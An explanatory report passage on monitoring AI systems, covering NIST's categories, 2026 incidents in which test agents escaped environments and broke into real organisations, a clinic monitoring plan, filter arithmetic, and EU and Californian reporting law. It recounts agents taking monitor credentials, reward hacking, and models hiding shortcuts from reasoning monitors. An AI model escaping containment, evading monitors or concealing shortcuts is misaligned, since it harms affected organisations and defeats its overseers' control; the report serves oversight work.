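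Large-scale impacts are the hardest to monitor. NIST asks whether the system promotes "human flourishing", a phrase that also appears in the White House's AI Action Plan. More concrete indicators might be whether one group of people suffers more errors than another, whether employers who use the same hiring tool all reject the same applicants, and whether doctors lose a skill once software does the work. No single party holds this information, and a harm can be spread so thinly over thousands of people that none of them notices it or files an incident report. Large-scale impacts also fit badly with NIST's own definition of monitoring, which leaves out indicators of how society is doing. Finding out whether doctors are losing a skill, for example, requires testing the doctors as well as the software.

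### Where practitioners and researchers differ

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Neither the workshop participants nor the researchers said much about operations or compliance. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, which is plausible because people who run a system deal with confused or careless users every day.

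The comparison is rough, however, because the workshop figures count individual remarks, while the literature figures count papers with at least one relevant excerpt. A single session with many remarks could therefore shift the workshop figures. The groups also overlap, since about 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers. Still, the comparison suggests that a monitoring plan based only on published research would probably pay too little attention to users.

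Some complaints applied to every category. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how to respond to an anomaly. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. An organisation that starts from the data it already has will probably track downtime well but learn little about whether anyone is worse off.

### Who is missing which information

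A monitoring plan also has to say where the information will come from. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, divide it into three kinds:

- Model integration and usage information shows who uses a model: which applications contain it, in which industries and countries.
- Application usage information shows how people use it, including misuse that users or filters have flagged and the activity logs of AI agents.
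- Impact and incident information covers the harm that follows, near misses, and broader effects such as lost jobs.

NIST's scheme includes almost nothing of the first kind because it leaves out adoption. A regulator with only the six categories might learn that a model gives bad answers without knowing whether two or two hundred hospitals rely on it. Stein and Dunlop suggest that governments could collect such figures, as they do in other industries. Britain's statistics office, for instance, continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies.

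Developers mostly don't know how others use their models. Rao and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of what developers disclose, which found that developers learn this only if a deployer monitors the use and tells them.

A host can see which customers send requests, how many, and when, but not what they do with the results. It may also have promised not to read the requests. When it hosts another company's model, it knows little about how that model works.

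Deployers see only their own cases, so a hospital that gets one strange answer can't tell whether it is a fluke or whether many other customers got the same answer. The hospital usually has no access to the training data and may not know that the developer recently changed the model.

The people affected know the damage best, but they may know less than anyone about the system that caused it. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that software made the decision. Stein and Dunlop blame these gaps in knowledge partly on AI companies, which had declined to commit to sharing information voluntarily. But companies can have good reasons to refuse. Rao and colleagues point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

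### Is it enough to watch deployed systems?

NIST's definition of monitoring starts at deployment. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise recommended combining safeguards across training, deployment and "post-deployment monitoring". But in the summer of 2026, AI agents caused several serious incidents during tests, before or outside any deployment.

The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test to measure the models' full ability. It later concluded in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected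 the activity.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alarm on June 27, and on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. People had this information, but no rule required them to act on it, so better coverage alone would not have solved the problem. The agents also obtained credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool, which is a good reason to keep a monitor out of reach of the system it watches.

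OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six of 141,006 test runs, according to *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026). *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed.

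Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Government testers had the same problem. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. The activity began on July 25. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers through general network monitoring and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

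The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Better containment would not remove the need for monitoring, because a company needs monitoring to find out that its containment has failed. Anthropic believed that its partner's environment had no internet connection, and the OpenAI models got out of an environment with no direct internet access.

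Testing also tends to combine the newest models with the weakest safeguards. Anthropic notes that hacking tests push models to be persistent and creative in getting round obstacles, and that testers run these tests many thousands of times. Even very rare misbehaviour is then likely to turn up.

Monitoring should also cover internal use and training, for similar reasons. Axios reported that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for succeeding by unintended means, which may have reinforced the behaviour behind the break-in. A company that starts monitoring only at release would find such behaviour after the model had learned it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also says that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

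Anthropic and AISI have already changed their practices. Anthropic now runs a classifier on its high-risk tests that blocks attempts to break out, ends the task and alerts a person. It had to modify the classifier for training so that the model wouldn't have an incentive to evade it. It has also extended its slower, after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its leading models as agents. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after adding real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

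### The burden and the trade secrets

Wider monitoring requires more reviewing, and the Anthropic figures give a sense of how much more it could involve. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a filter caught all six but also raised a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless runs, reviewers would get about 141 false alarms, or more than twenty for every real one. People who see mostly false alarms start to dismiss alarms without much scrutiny. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.

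Not every test needs this treatment. A model that answers multiple-choice questions, with no tools and no network, can't break into anything, so a company can safely leave it unmonitored. It makes more sense to start monitoring when a system can take actions than when it gets its first customer. That would cover most of the dangerous tests and leave out many low-risk ones. Smaller testing organisations would still bear a cost, since Anthropic now asks every outside group that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to monitor those tests continuously.

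The other objection concerns trade secrets. Records of training and internal tests can reveal how a company builds its models, and participants in NIST's workshops said that much of the information relevant to monitoring is proprietary. This is a strong argument against publishing all the records or sending them to a regulator, but a weak one against a company monitoring its own tests, because the records can stay inside the company.

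A reasonable compromise is for the company to keep full records and report only certain serious events. The Decoder reported a similar proposal from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply.

The weakness is that the company decides what counts as serious. OpenAI's staff, for example, judged in June that their alarm didn't require stopping the test. An outsider should therefore be able to inspect some of the records, including the ones the company thought unimportant. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all asked METR for an independent review after their incidents, but they did so voluntarily, and AISI says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

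### An agent that handles appointment requests

Suppose a group of ten clinics uses an AI agent to answer patients' messages. The agent books, moves and cancels appointments, and passes anything urgent to a nurse. A software supplier built it on a model that a large developer trained and hosts.

Before choosing indicators, the clinics should write down what the agent is for, how people might misuse it, and what the system's limits are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically. For example, a violent former partner might pose as a patient to find out when that patient will be at the clinic. One limit might be that the agent can see the calendar but not test results.

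The plan below follows NIST's categories and adds a row for testing. The thresholds are invented, and real clinics would set them from their own records.

| What to watch | How often | Who watches | What triggers a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages that the agent treated as routine | Daily | Duty nurse | One confirmed case: staff take over all messages about symptoms |
| Bookings with the wrong patient, doctor or time | Weekly | Reception manager | More than 1% of bookings: the supplier investigates |
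| Outages and slow replies | Continuously | Supplier | No reply for five minutes: messages go to reception |
| Patients who give up or ask for a person, by age and language | Monthly | Clinic manager | Any group at twice the overall rate: staff read its conversations |
| Release of a patient's details to someone else | Continuously | Supplier's security team | One case: the supplier cuts off the agent's access to records |
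| Medical advice, which the clinics' rules forbid the agent to give | Weekly | Compliance officer | Three cases in a month, or one that affected care: the supplier changes the settings |
| Waiting times and missed appointments across the area | Quarterly | Local health authority | A growing gap between richer and poorer districts: the authority and the clinics review the agent |
| New versions in testing | Every run | Supplier | Any contact with real patients or live records: the test stops |

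The top row needs the most care. Say patients send 5,000 messages a week and the agent wrongly treats three urgent ones as routine. If the nurse reads a random 200 messages a week, the chance of seeing at least one of the three is about 12%, and finding the problem would take about two months on average. The nurse would do much better to read every routine message that mentions a symptom. That might mean reading 400 messages a week, but it would catch all three mistakes as long as those patients mentioned a symptom.

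Even then the clinics would face NIST's ground-truth problem on a small scale, because a patient who gave up on the agent and went to an emergency department would appear only in the hospital's records. The clinics would miss such cases unless they arranged for the hospital to report them.

Scheduled checks aren't enough either, because the developer might update the model between them, and the agent might then respond differently to "tight chest". The clinics' contract should require the supplier to warn them of such changes, and the supplier should first test the new version on a few hundred old messages for which staff already know the right response. NIST's participants asked whether dates or events should determine when to monitor, and in this case both should.

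A single practice with two receptionists couldn't do all the monitoring in the table. It could leave outages, security and testing to the supplier, and the district figures to the health authority. But a nurse should still read the symptom messages every day, because a missed emergency is the failure most likely to kill someone.

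## How is a deployed AI system monitored, step by step?

Suppose a man writes to the clinics' appointment agent, gives his former partner's name and date of birth, and asks for the time of "my" next appointment. The agent checks the calendar and tells him Thursday at ten. Nobody at the clinics has read the exchange, and several stages of monitoring determine whether anyone will. The system logs the exchange, fast filters check it as it happens, slower programs re-examine whatever the filters flag, other programs search the stored logs for patterns, and people judge the remaining cases.

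*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly this sequence at companies that provide AI systems. In the clinic example, the developer would run filters on all its customers' traffic, and the clinics' software supplier could add its own filters for the agent.

### What goes into the log

Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording the inputs and outputs, along with the model's version and settings. The version matters because the developer may replace the model before investigators test it, and the new one may give a different answer to the same question.

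A transcript of the conversation covers most of what happened with a simple chatbot, because all it can do is answer. An agent also acts through tools, which are programs that let it search a calendar, send an email or run code, and the transcript leaves those actions out. The man's transcript contains a polite question and a correct answer. An investigator would also need to know which patient's entry the agent opened, which phone number the request came from, and whether the clinic had that number on file.

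A useful log for an agent includes every tool call with its result, and the permissions the agent had at the time. Sidhu and colleagues also want a dated record of changes to the system, including its training, safeguards and tool access. If the supplier gave the agent access to the cancellation list on Monday and patients began losing appointments on Tuesday, that record would save days of work finding the cause.

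The entries also need a common label that links them. One request can set off forty tool calls, or the agent can hand part of the job to other agents, and without the label an investigator will find a list of ordinary events with no sign of how they are connected. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems agents use today may not support this kind of tracing.

They also recommend storing logs in a form that reveals tampering and recording who has opened them. This matters more with agents, since one with broad access to a computer might be able to edit the evidence of what it did.

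Even a very good log doesn't show who was typing or what they did with the answer. A fuller log also contains more information about patients, and replacing their names with codes doesn't always protect their privacy.

### From the first filter to a human reviewer

Real-time classifiers run on every request and answer, so they have to be fast and inexpensive to run. They work best on content that is dangerous no matter who asks for it, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. The man's question contains no such content. Hundreds of patients send the clinics the same sentence, and his is harmful because of who he is, which isn't in the text.

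A check on the agent's action would work better here. The supplier could stop the agent from reading out an appointment unless the request comes from the patient's own number. Timing also matters more with agents, because flagging an email an hour after the agent sent it doesn't undo the sending. That is a good reason for the real-time monitoring that AISI added to its tests.

Slower classifiers then re-examine the flagged conversations. They can consider the whole conversation, which often changes the meaning of a message. For example, a question about fatal doses is less alarming after an hour of revision for a pharmacology exam. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer for agents is now commonly another large language model, which examines the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. This stage can discard false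 alarms, but it can't catch anything the fast filter missed, because it never receives those conversations.

Periodic analysis of the stored logs can recover some of them. Every night or every week, programs search the logs for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. This is the first stage with much chance of finding the man, for instance if he had asked about three different patients from the same number. But an analysis that runs on Sunday night comes too late for an appointment on Thursday, and it can't find anything the company never logged or has already deleted.

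Reviewers triage the remaining flags, deciding whether each one is genuine, how serious it is and which team should deal with it. They can also use information from outside the log, most simply by ringing the patient. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the industry has no standard way to classify incidents, so one company's "severe" may be another's "moderate". They also worry about the number of alerts, and suggest merging duplicates and ranking the rest, provided that the software never hides an alert that is severe or of a new kind.

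They would have each organisation set a target for the average time between the start of an incident and its detection, and respond to a missed target by, for example, bringing in outside auditors. The detection delay plus the time people take to respond is T in the cost test for choosing between monitoring and restriction.

### Warning, suspension or repair

The right response depends on whether the problem comes from a user or from the system. A company can warn a user, limit what the account can do or suspend it, and in rare cases it may call the police. The clinics could block the man's number, but he can get another one. The supplier can protect every patient from this trick by changing the agent to send appointment times only to the number on file. It can then search the old logs for other cases where the agent gave appointment times to strangers, and the clinics can warn the patients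 affected.

Emergency repairs are often temporary. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models for other businesses. Faulty code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. They improvised a fix in 22.4% of cases and went back to an earlier version or setting in 15.2%, since both are usually faster than changing code. Another 19.7% cleared up without intervention. Engineers are right to restore the service first, but someone then has to fix the underlying fault, which is easy to forget once the alarms stop.

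### Why a flag is not proof

Dangerous conversations are probably a tiny share of the total, so even a very accurate filter will be wrong about most of what it flags. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous. Its fast filter catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A slower review then keeps 90% of the dangerous conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The last column assumes that a person needs five minutes per conversation and works an eight-hour shift.

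| Conversations left | Dangerous | Harmless | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any filter | 100 | about 100 million | about 1 million |
| After the fast filter | 95 | about 100,000 | about 1,040 |
| After the slower review | about 86 | about 1,000 | about 11 |

The slower review makes an otherwise impossible job manageable for a small team, but about twelve out of thirteen conversations that reach the team are still harmless.

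Each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged conversation is dangerous by the share of dangerous conversations it keeps, divided by the share of harmless ones it keeps. The odds start at about one in a million. The fast filter multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.001 = 950 and the slower review by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, which gives 0.0855, or roughly 1 to 12. Catching more of the dangerous conversations barely raises their share of what the team receives. With a perfect fast filter, the team would receive 90 dangerous conversations among 1,090 instead of 86 among 1,086. Cutting the fast filter's false alarms by 90% would bring the dangerous share to nearly half.

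A company that suspended accounts based on the fast filter alone would act on about 100,000 harmless conversations a day. If it waited for the slower review, it would still act on about 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year. It makes sense to let an automatic flag trigger a minor, reversible action, such as refusing one answer, and to require a person's judgement before any action that would lead to a user losing an account or being visited by the police.

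Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they judge 95% of cases correctly, they will confirm about 81 of the dangerous conversations and wrongly confirm 50 of the harmless ones. Nearly four in ten of their confirmed cases would be harmless, so suspended users need a way to appeal.

Looking at accounts over time can help. Suppose the traffic comes from 10 million accounts with ten conversations a day each. In a month, about 30,000 innocent accounts would have at least one conversation flagged at both stages. If false alarms were random, only about 45 accounts would have two. The real figure would be much higher, because a novelist writing about a poisoner will set off the same filter repeatedly. A rule that waits for two flags will also miss a dangerous user who asks only once.

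The calculation also assumes that the slower review discards 99% of the false alarms it receives. These are the harmless conversations that look most dangerous, so a classifier that passes on 1% of ordinary traffic to the team in testing might pass on 10% of them. The team would then receive 10,000 false alarms a day and need more than a hundred reviewers. A developer should therefore test the slower review on conversations that the fast filter has flagged.

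### What automated monitors miss

In the same example, 14 or 15 dangerous conversations a day never reach a person. The fast filter misses five of them. Staff can't measure these misses by reading a random sample, because they would have to read about 20 million unflagged conversations to find one. The usual alternative is to plant test cases and count how many the monitors catch, but this only covers dangers the testers have thought of.

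Reports from people provide another check. Chen and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Users, engineers and other people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The share was higher for the AI services partly because they were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service and used a less varied set of monitors. An ordinary monitor might raise an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. This can detect an outage but not fluent wrong answers, because the calls that return them count as successful.

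These incidents were mostly reliability failures, such as slow or broken services, so the 38.3% doesn't measure the share of misuse that monitors miss. The data also come from one company and are nearly three years old, and the monitors have probably improved since. But the study could count only incidents that a person or a monitor noticed, so it can't show how many both missed.

The monitors' alarms were false 11.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% in other services. The 11.0% is a share of alarms, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.1% in the invented example, which is a share of harmless conversations. More than 99.9% of the invented filter's alarms are false. Microsoft's monitors do much better because service failures are far more common than conversations about nerve agents, and easier to define.

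Reports from people were false less often (6.6%), but engineers had to pass 14.3% of them on to another team, compared with about 9% of the monitors' alarms, which usually identify the service that failed. Even so, a deployer needs a complaints line that somebody reads, because the person most likely to discover the man's request to the clinics is his former partner, when she finds him waiting in the car park.

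OpenAI has compared automated monitoring with employee reports in a narrower setting, the coding agents used by its own staff. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported the results of the first five months. Of tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 raised a moderate-severity alert, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to investigate properly. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and some that they hadn't.

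This is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal problems that both the employees and the monitor overlooked. The sessions also came from one company's staff doing similar work, so monitoring a public chatbot would probably produce many more false alarms. The system checked actions only after the agent had taken them, though OpenAI hopes to make it fast enough to check them beforehand.

### What developers say they do

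Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers in July 2026. Eight explicitly offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. Seven describe monitoring users. Six describe monitoring outputs, and the other five are vague about it. Six have a channel for reporting problems, and about half describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Four have a clear route for employees to raise concerns.

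Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly mention a way to trace their models or outputs in other people's products. NVIDIA says it embeds watermarks that identify AI-made content, and Microsoft offers its customers tools for monitoring the systems they build. Such tracing is the weakest area in the survey, so most developers depend on reports from deployers such as the clinics.

The survey covers what companies publish, which Sidhu and colleagues say doesn't reflect everything the companies do. For example, they found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, although the company's cyber programme includes it. They rated Google DeepMind's commitment on outputs as vague, but three months later Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a section on monitoring after launch and enforcement against accounts. A gap in the survey is therefore a reason to ask the company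 about it. A tick doesn't show how many flags a company receives or how long they go unread.

### When the response spoils the signal

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This can help a monitor distinguish actions that look the same. An agent that deletes a file may be making space or hiding a mistake, and the reasoning may show which. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called monitoring this reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety, but accepted that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

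A developer that finds evidence of bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning will naturally want to train it away. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did something like this by accident, when it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means scoring well on a task in a way its designers didn't intend, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

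Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety report. Words related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

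If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 112 to about 459. The penalty made the reasoning less informative and did not improve the behaviour.

Training changes a model in whatever way lowers the penalty. When the penalty depends on the model's reasoning, the model can lower it by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and nothing in the penalty favours taking fewer. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

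A developer can still act on what it reads, as long as it doesn't train the model directly on the monitor's verdict. It can block the action, suspend the account or repair the task that rewarded the shortcut. It can also keep at least one monitor entirely out of training, to check independently whether the repair worked. This approach may leave known bad behaviour in the model for longer while engineers look for its source, and a company with a release date will be tempted to train on the verdict instead because it is quicker.

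The same thing can happen with people. If the clinics fined their supplier for every flagged booking, the supplier could avoid the fines by fixing the agent or by making the filter less sensitive, and the second is cheaper. The clinics would do better to pay the supplier for correcting mistakes and check a sample of bookings themselves.

Training penalties are only one threat to monitorability. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening.

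A company could easily overlook such a decline in its own figures. If the fast filter in the invented example caught 80% of dangerous conversations instead of 95%, the review team would receive about 1,072 cases a day instead of 1,086. No reviewer would notice the difference, but the number of dangerous conversations that never reached the team would nearly double, from about 14 to 28 a day. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating monitors on a regular schedule and after every major change to the system. Developers should repeat the planted tests at the same time, because they can't detect a weakened filter from the daily workload.

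## What do current laws require companies to watch and report?

Companies that monitor their AI systems mostly do so by choice, but laws in the European Union and a few US states now make some of this work compulsory. The EU's AI Act covers organisations that sell or use AI in sensitive settings and, under separate rules, the developers of general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers only the developers of the most advanced models and deals mainly with catastrophes. If someone dies because an AI system misjudged an emergency call, European law will usually require a report, but California's won't. California's law may require a report when a model deceives its own developer, even where European law does not.

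### European duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's most extensive monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing job applicants or ranking emergency calls, or because it is part of a product that already has to meet EU safety rules, such as a medical device. The clinics' appointment agent is a borderline case. Booking appointments isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but triage of emergency patients is, so the agent's classification depends largely on how the supplier describes its job of passing urgent messages to a nurse.

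The AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that puts a system on the market. *Article 72*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

Deployers hold much of this information, and they also have duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, monitor the system and pass relevant findings to the provider. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for harms that emerge slowly. If an employer takes a year to notice that its hiring tool rejects older applicants, it may already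 have deleted the first six months of logs.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident and depends on the harm:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, or for a widespread breach of EU law.
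- **10 days** for a death.
- **15 days** for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination.

These are outer limits, because a provider must report as soon as it finds a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate and correct the problem, but during the investigation it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

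Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so Article 73 covers them only for breaches of fundamental rights. The maker of software that reads head scans would report a missed bleed under the device rules. The maker might need to report under the AI Act if the software worked much worse for one ethnic group.

### Which European duties apply now?

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The reasons given in its preamble are that technical standards and national authorities were late and that compliance was proving more burdensome than expected.

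| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Developer | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Provider | Formally since August 2, 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
| Monitor high-risk systems in use, keep logs and suspend risky use (Article 26) | Deployer | From December 2, 2027 for listed uses, and August 2, 2028 for regulated products |

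Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postpones the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A regulator would therefore struggle to enforce either article before December 2027, even though the Omnibus doesn't postpone the articles themselves. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans also isn't due until September 2027.

Even then, many systems will stay outside the rules. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without taking on the high-risk duties. The exemption ends when the company significantly changes the design, and for systems meant for public authorities it ends in August 2030 at the latest. Software companies update their products often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. A company could also put off a useful redesign to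 avoid the duties.

### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. A developer whose model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incidents, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The reports go to the European AI Office, part of the Commission. This duty applies wherever the model is used, whether or not that use is high-risk.

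Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models, mostly through the AI Office. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, describes the Commission's three main powers. It can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate the model under Article 92 if the documents are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, and request corrective measures under Article 93. The EU AI Act also lets it appoint outside experts for an evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

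Under the Omnibus, the AI Office now also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions such as regulated products. For these systems, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to preserve data. If the company refuses, the Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

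### How European monitoring turns into restriction

A finding can lead to a restriction at several points in the AI Act, and at the earliest of these the deployer must act before any regulator does. If a deployer has reason to think a system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26 requires it to stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. A hospital manager, for example, could have to make that decision with very little evidence.

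After an incident report, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which under general EU product law can include ordering a withdrawal or recall. That is a short time to understand a failure that the provider may still be investigating. An authority will probably be cautious with a system that could kill someone and let most others stay in use.

For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office can discuss the problem with the developer first, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, but these powers don't help much once the developer has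 published the model's weights.

The Omnibus also links monitoring to a ban. Since December 2, 2026, EU law has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. If a system isn't intended for this but can foreseeably do it, the ban applies only when the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, including ones to correct misuse that people observe or report. So a general image generator may become illegal if its provider doesn't watch for abuse and act on complaints.

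### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and explain how they follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These are due every three months by default, though a developer can set another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

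All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the same office. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds in the law:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
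4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer has 15 days to report an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

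The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach of "trust but verify". A November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, led by Scott Singer and co-written by Ziosi and others, explains the argument more fully. Lawmakers face an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may let serious harm happen first. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then check whether the companies' claims are true.

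NTIA faced a similar dilemma in 2024 and also chose to gather evidence first. California went further by requiring companies to supply some of that evidence.

So far the law relies more on what companies say than on verification. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance. An earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have required audits, created a regulatory board and prohibited some deployments. SB 53 has indirect checks, since it protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that exaggerates its precautions takes a legal risk, especially if its own engineers know the truth, but someone has to notice the exaggeration first. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers accept that California needs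 to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version counted only incidents tied to critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Companies can therefore use one test for both states, but any gaps in California's definition will also exist in New York's.

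CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives the reporting deadline under New York's RAISE Act as 72 hours, much shorter than California's ordinary deadline but longer than its emergency one. The paper also reports that RAISE, unlike most of the frameworks it covers, doesn't protect whistleblowers. This is a weakness for the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, because probably only the developer's employees will know about it.

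Illinois has followed California too. The Carnegie report describes its framework as similar to SB 53 and inspired by it.

### One event under both laws

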